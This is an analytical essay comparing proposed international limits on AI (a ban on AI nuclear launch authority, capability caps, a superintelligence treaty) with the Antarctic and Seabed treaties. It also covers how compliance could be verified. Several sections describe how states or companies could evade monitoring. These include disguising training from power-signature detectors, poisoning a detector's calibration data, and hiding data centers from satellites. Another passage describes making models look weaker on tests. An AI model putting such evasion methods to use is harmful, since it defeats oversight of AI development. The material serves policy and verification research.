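Hardly anyone argues that AI should have launch authority, but it is difficult to decide what counts as human control. Suppose an AI warning system tells a president that missiles will land in 12 minutes and recommends a launch. A president who agrees has formally made the decision, but with no other information and no time to get any. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that a human must have enough time and information to authorize any lethal force. This is a better rule than requiring only formal approval, but it is harder to apply because nobody can say how many minutes are enough. The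 Seabed Treaty has a similar problem, because it is unclear how long a drone must lie on the bottom before it counts as "emplaced."

A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons meets several of the conditions that helped the Antarctic and seabed bans. Giving AI this authority has little military value, since officers can already launch the weapons and missile submarines protect a state's ability to retaliate. Only the nine nuclear-armed states could break the ban. Violations would be very hard to detect, because the evidence would be software inside some of a government's most secret systems. But Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that weak monitoring can be enough when a state gains little by cheating.

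Amir goes further, arguing that the rule is self-enforcing because a military whose machines can escalate without permission endangers itself first. If so, each government should keep humans in charge whatever it expects its rivals to do. The ban would then be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, mostly recording what governments already wanted. It could still matter in a crisis, if leaders who feared a surprise attack on their capital were tempted to automate retaliation.

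### The capability limits proposed in November 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each company would promise not to cross a capability limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

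They suggested perplexity as a shared yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* pieces (words or parts of words), and the model gave the correct piece a probability of *q* each time, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *q* over all the pieces

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely choices. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

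Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he also listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies later use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on loss would push them to do more of this. A company might also make a model look weaker than it is, for example by excluding the kind of text used in the test from its training data.

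These are serious objections to using perplexity as the only measure. A company could obey the limit while its models became more dangerous, much as a navy could obey a ban on resting drones on the seabed by making them hover just above it. But they are not objections to limits in general, and Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from building its own successors without human oversight.

Many others in the industry want some way to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. A joint statement described by The Decoder asks for the ability to brake if necessary, but not for a stop. Its signers include Kaplan, Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models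 in September and said this had "a real competitive cost," according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Constantin also points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Seabed Treaty's procedure for checking compliance is weak, but its negotiators at least agreed on a 12-mile limit.

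A movable limit is also only partly non-armament. The Antarctic Treaty closed a continent to armies and included no plan to reopen it, while OpenAI expects its limits to loosen. By the time companies reached a limit, they would have spent heavily to get there and would have customers waiting for the next model. The Pentagon had no such investment in seabed missiles. Like a cap on warheads, a cap on capability is hard to check, because someone has to measure each model.

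### A ban on superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Article I would forbid each party to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

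Nobody knows exactly when a system would reach that point, so the draft also bans activities that bring it materially closer, including training above a compute threshold and some research into better algorithms. People could keep using today's models, and companies could still develop specialized systems such as self-driving cars. The draft treats any unauthorized project that exceeds its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the developer's intent. This avoids a weakness of the Seabed Treaty, which requires other countries to show that a structure was "specifically designed" for forbidden weapons.

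The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures to disrupt a project. The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

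The general idea has much wider support than this draft. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that by late 2025 about 68,000 people had signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, but Altman and Brockman think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or abroad.

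How much a government would give up under such a ban depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose being the only state with superintelligence is worth 100 points, being the only one without it is worth −100, and a disaster would take 2,000 points from every state. If there is a 10 percent chance of disaster once anyone builds it, every state loses an average of 200 points from that risk. A state then gets −100 if it builds alone, −200 if both it and its rival build, −300 if only its rival builds, and zero if neither does. As in the earlier example of rival Antarctic bases, each state should stay out only if it thinks its rival will probably do so too.

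If the chance of disaster is only 2 percent, the average loss falls to 40 points. Building alone is now worth 60 and being left behind is worth −140, so each state should build whether or not its rival does. With these numbers, a treaty could succeed by reassuring both sides if the chance of disaster is above 5 percent, but below that it would have to rely on punishment.

Expert opinion does not settle which situation governments are in. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. The other 62 percent presumably gave lower estimates or none.

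Supporters of a ban expect governments to change their minds. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a country that understood the threat would have no reason to race and would want to help enforce a treaty. This is right if disaster is nearly certain, as the book claims, because a lead would then be worthless. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent might sign the treaty, but it would still want to build superintelligence if it expected a rival to build it.

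### How the candidates compare

The table applies the six conditions drawn from the Antarctic and seabed bans, using the same rough scores. The detection scores are especially uncertain because they depend on what inspectors could learn about software and data centers.

| Condition | AI authority over nuclear launch | Capability limit | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Strong | Weak | Weak |
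| Substitute elsewhere | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Visible boundary | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Detectable violations | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Few capable states | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Side benefit | Weak | Weak | Partial |

Weaker AI systems can partly substitute for stronger ones. Few companies can build the most capable models today, but OpenAI expects those capabilities to spread beyond a few leading laboratories. The superintelligence draft does better on side benefits because only members could own or run the most important AI chips, and they would do so under supervision. A country that left would lose that access.

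### How advocates use older bans

Advocates of AI limits usually cite more famous treaties than these two. To show that red lines are possible, the Global Call lists agreements on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines, a general ban on nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, human cloning and the high seas, but it does not mention Antarctica or the seabed.

Most of these examples concern things that already existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention led to the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that factories were already making. Both treaties are good evidence that governments can give up something useful, but not that they can agree to stay out of something new. The 2005 declaration on human cloning is the closest to an early ban, but it is not legally binding.

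Aaron Scher, the lead author of the superintelligence draft, uses precedents more cautiously. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol to show that governments have done similar things "to some extent." Scher did not want the audience to conclude that the new treaty would be normal. The written draft says that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, but does not show that it will work for AI.

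The Outer Space Treaty is the closest parallel to the two treaties to appear in this debate. Quartz reported that Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argued that it offers a roadmap for international rules on AI. Antarctica and the seabed are mentioned in informal online discussions of AI bans, where the usual reply is that armed forces had better places for their weapons anyway. That reply is mostly right about the seabed, but it overlooks the armed rivalry on the Antarctic Peninsula.

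The older treaties also show why wording matters. The Antarctic negotiators spent more than a month on whether to ban peaceful nuclear explosions, and people still argue about "emplace" more than fifty years after diplomats chose the word. The Global Call gives examples of red lines but does not commit to any of them. When a critic objected online that the central question was where to draw the lines, Segerie, one of the organizers, answered that the exact wording had to come from negotiations. That is reasonable for a petition, which needs signatures from people who disagree about details. But the campaign also wants a working agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks out of reach.

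### A general technology with no geographic edge

AI has no boundary comparable to the Antarctic Treaty's line at 60° south or the Seabed Treaty's 12-mile limit. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and part of a protein design in one day without any change that an inspector could count. They conclude that arms control for AI rests on a category error, because AI is a general capability rather than a class of weapons. According to a footnote, Claude largely wrote this part of their article, based on a conversation with one of them.

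AI also seems to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone," where a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and the whole economy uses it. Shaw and colleagues support early restraint but accept this. They think the danger depends less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it may shape.

A ban on one use avoids much of this difficulty because it does not need to freeze the technology. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note that some arms control agreements prohibit a weapon but leave the underlying technology available. The Seabed Treaty, for example, did not restrict submarines or undersea engineering. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for stopping a new weapon, covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Surgeons and surveyors could still use lasers, and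 armies could still use them to measure distance.

A ban on AI launch authority could work the same way. A government could use a model to forecast weather, repair submarines and study satellite pictures, as long as the model had no authority to order a launch. The ban would apply only to the model's role in the chain of command. This approach does not help with a capability limit or a ban on superintelligence, because both restrict the technology itself.

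### The value of staying ahead

The superpowers gave up little by agreeing to keep weapons off the seabed, but leading countries expect a great deal from AI. Dodge and Hochberg argue that a country will need its own advanced AI to be a great power, for both economic and military reasons. OpenAI expects advanced AI to help develop medicines, protect infrastructure and solve old scientific problems. A government that stopped developing AI early might lose all these benefits to avoid a danger that would never have arisen.

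A country that agreed to limits would also have to trust its rivals. Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts would force American companies to comply. They also think China favors limits because it is behind and wants time to catch up. Their evidence comes mainly from China's conduct under trade agreements, and also from German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The prediction may therefore be too confident, but their concern about uneven enforcement is reasonable.

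Amir makes a similar point about trust without assuming bad faith by either side. A pause requires each country to slow down today, when its rival may already have refused to. Within a year after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, a Chinese manufacturer was producing chips of the restricted type.

Some uses of AI could be closed off in advance because governments can value a technology without valuing every use of it. The United States wanted nuclear power at McMurdo but had no real need for nuclear explosions there. Likewise, governments can want AI very much and have no use for an AI that launches missiles.

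Scher and colleagues instead want to restrict AI development in general. They argue that waiting makes a ban harder. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as anyone who might train another. By then, more chips will also have spread, and secret government data centers may exist. The failed talks on satellite weapons support this argument. But AI may already be as versatile and widely used as satellites were when those talks began, in which case the same history suggests that a broad ban would fail.

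### When private companies lead

Governments controlled the military forces that the Antarctic and seabed treaties restrained. General Dynamics could make a film about seabed missiles, but it could not deploy the missiles without the Pentagon. AI companies can develop and release powerful systems on their own, and Shaw and colleagues warn that these companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules. Competition also gives each company a reason to continue even when its leaders would prefer to slow down.

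International law has dealt with private activity before. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and the superintelligence draft would require each party to prevent forbidden development within its borders. The AI industry's concentration might even help, because governments could start with a few companies instead of thousands.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them. According to Amir, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and the weakness that had caused concern also existed in rival systems. The order worked because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. No government could recall a model this way once its developer had published the files and people around the world had downloaded them.

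## Whether Antarctic-style inspection could work for AI

Companies build and run their most capable AI models in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. Inspectors could enter these buildings, as they enter Antarctic stations, or watch them from outside, as the Seabed Treaty allows on the ocean floor. Both methods would help other countries find the chips, but it is much harder to find out what they are being used for.

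The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval for training above 10^22. Companies could still run existing models, often on the same chips used for training, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work.

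### What inspectors could see in a data center

An inspector would recognize a data center at once from its racks and cooling equipment, and could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. Each country would submit its register within 120 days of joining and update it at least every 90 days. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. This part of the job resembles Antarctic inspection, because an unlisted rack of chips would be suspicious, just as an unlisted hut would be in Antarctica.

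A rack of AI chips looks the same whether it is training a model or running one. Antarctic inspectors have the same difficulty with antennas, but with AI it is worse because a violation can be over quickly. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second during efficient training. With *N* chips, a run of 10^24 operations therefore takes about 10^9/*N* seconds. For 100,000 chips that is 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The 36 hours' notice that American inspectors gave in the Ross Sea in 2020 would be enough time for a dozen such runs. A finished AI model is a file, so its owner can copy it to a disk and carry it away, which isn't possible with a missile base.

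Occasional visits are therefore not enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing access, backed by tamper-proof cameras and by measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

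### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could start with a data center's own logs. Since a cheating owner could falsify these, inspectors could test them by repeating a sample of the declared work on computers they trust and comparing the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on the connection between a data center and the outside world. The device would compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for everything passing in or out. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matched the recorded hashes.

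Electricity use is another source of evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Software was trained to recognize permitted work and flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

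The weakness is that someone has to record the permitted work on the owner's chips first. Kimpson found that 90 seconds of training, slipped into about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level, could stop the software from detecting one kind of hidden training at all. The software raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have had no warning. A test with an undisguised training run would not have revealed the problem, because the software still caught those. The experiment was also small, using one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, far smaller than leading models.

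Inspectors would still have to enter the site to supervise the sensor's first recording closely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. This is plausible for a few hundred large data centers, but inspecting them would take many more trained people than the small teams that visit Antarctica every few years.

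*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are ready sooner, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

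### The secrets inspectors might learn

Baker and colleagues name models, data and code as the information most in need of protection. A rival that stole a model would get the result of an entire training program without paying for it. But the superintelligence draft would require a developer to show officials all its training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP. Officials would see the data under supervision, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. They could still remember what they had read, and a better training method might be simple enough to explain in a short conversation.

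In this respect a leading data center resembles the American installations on the seabed, which the United States refused to open, more than it resembles an Antarctic station. It may hold a company's most valuable property and also do work for an army or an intelligence agency. The draft would let sensitive facilities rely more on automatic checks and admit foreign inspectors less freely. That might persuade defense ministries to accept the treaty, but a rival would be most suspicious of these facilities.

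The draft also gives a much weaker right to visit a suspected secret site than exists in Antarctica, where the host cannot refuse. A surprise inspection would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The country under inspection would also have to approve the inspectors, and could receive at most 20 such visits a year. Once the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site.

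Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The veto would matter less at declared data centers, where inspectors would already be present, than at undeclared ones, which a government that meant to cheat would presumably use. For undeclared sites, the draft is therefore closer to the Seabed Treaty than to the Antarctic Treaty.

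### What other countries could see from outside

Satellites are good at finding large data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100s. That many computers may fit in a building of only 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few ordinary buildings that small have. One automatic classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

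The table combines their findings with the training times given by Scher and colleagues.

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Visibility from outside, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually visible |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Doubtful, because the cooling resembles a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 100 | 117 days | Very poor, because everything fits in a 12-meter container |
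| 16 | 2 years | Very poor |

So a government could break the limit in 12 days with a data center that satellites would probably miss. A real run might take longer if training were less efficient than assumed, but even a month would leave little time to notice and respond. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden data centers with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

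Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. A more precise meter could pick up the rhythm of AI training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

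They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one, varying the amount of work in each step by an extreme amount, worked well. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small training experiments, it also raised the computing needed by 93 to 267 percent. The results are encouraging, but the power data were simulated, and other machines with a similar cycle could set off the alarm. The meter can be outside the computer hall, but someone still has to attach it to the building's power supply, which a satellite cannot do.

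Chip sales may be the best evidence of what satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more work could trace most of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

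New chips are easier to follow. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher estimated that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip before it left. The Antarctic and seabed bans have no such checkpoint, because states can build a hut or a steel capsule almost anywhere. But tracking would have to start early, because it cannot find chips that have already disappeared.

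### Advance notice of training runs

Antarctic Treaty parties must report their expeditions in advance but do not need permission for them. Under the superintelligence draft, a government would have to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, with an estimate of its size, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft treaty's technical staff could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders.

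Requiring approval might prevent the neglect that has undermined Antarctic reporting, because a company that failed to report a training run could not lawfully start it, whereas a polar agency that skips a form can still send its ship. However, each government could delay the other's research or learn what the other's companies were planning.

Reports would be useful only if inspectors could check them against the total work the chips had done. A data center with 10,000 H100s training models efficiently can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, so a forbidden run of just over 10^24 would take only 4 percent of its capacity. If the declared work accounted for 95 percent, the owner could have hidden a forbidden run in the rest. Chips also stand idle for ordinary reasons, such as repairs, so inspectors would need very accurate accounts or a separate way of detecting training.

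Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin with a simpler form of notice, telling each other about major training runs and exchanging confidential descriptions of their most important systems without revealing the models themselves. Neither government could rely on these reports alone, but inspectors could check them later.

The United States has a voluntary arrangement that applies later in the process. Newsday reported that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. This check can keep a dangerous system off the market, but it comes too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from creating one, because the developer already has it.

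### A limit that loses its meaning

The Antarctic Treaty's boundary at 60° south has not moved since 1959, and stations south of it stay covered without any revision to the treaty. A compute threshold for AI would have to be lowered over time to keep covering equally capable models, because researchers keep finding ways to train them with fewer operations.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Suppose a model that governments consider too dangerous needs 10^25 FLOP to train today, ten times the limit. After *t* years, an equally capable model needs

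10^25 / 6^*t* FLOP

If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to train a given model sixfold each year, a model that now needs 10^25 operations would fit under the limit of 10^24 when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. Anyone with an approved training run could then build the model, even if the treaty's text hadn't changed and every country had obeyed it. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year, which would take about 2.1 years.

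To keep up with a sixfold gain each year, governments would have to lower the limit from 10^24 operations to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 4.6 × 10^21 after three. The three-year limit would be below the level at which the draft requires any report, and 16 H100s, which nobody has to declare, could reach it in about three and a half days. Detection would also get harder, because after 1.3 years a data center with 1,000 chips could do what had taken 10,000, and satellites would probably miss the smaller one.

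Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would cut the operations needed for the model in this example from 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^24 almost at once.

Drafters have known for years that a fixed compute limit would become outdated as efficiency improved. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP and a conference at least once a year to review it, whereas the Seabed Treaty's parties met three times and then stopped. Even a yearly meeting might be too slow, because efficiency could rise sixfold between meetings. Under the superintelligence draft, the head of the technical staff could lower the limit immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse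 after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

Advocates also disagree on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range that equals nearly four years of progress at the sixfold annual rate. A 2025 plan by Miotti and others uses the highest limit, although improving algorithms were a reason to set it lower than in 2023. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, so a ban at that level would no longer come before the first such models.

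Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. This might keep the limit effective for longer, but would be even harder to check. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so governments could interview many of them and watch where they work. A small group with ordinary computers could still escape notice, and Scher has called this one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that who does the checking affects both political support for an agreement and the risk to security.

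### The auditors under the White House accord

Outside checks on AI companies are about to begin in the United States, in a much weaker form than Antarctic inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published a list. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

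An Antarctic station has to admit observers sent by a rival government, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, the auditor presumably sees only what the company agrees to show, and a company could withhold information without breaking any law. An auditor who wants to keep a client also has a reason to soften criticism.

The audits could still be useful at home by catching careless mistakes and teaching auditors how to examine a model without leaking it, a skill international inspectors would also need. But a report from a firm hired by OpenAI would probably not convince the Chinese government that OpenAI was keeping to a training limit. Americans would be just as doubtful about an auditor hired by a Chinese company. No Chinese company has signed the accord.

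The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Binding commitments would make it harder for an American company to turn an auditor away, but they would not give American and Chinese inspectors the right to enter data centers in each other's countries.
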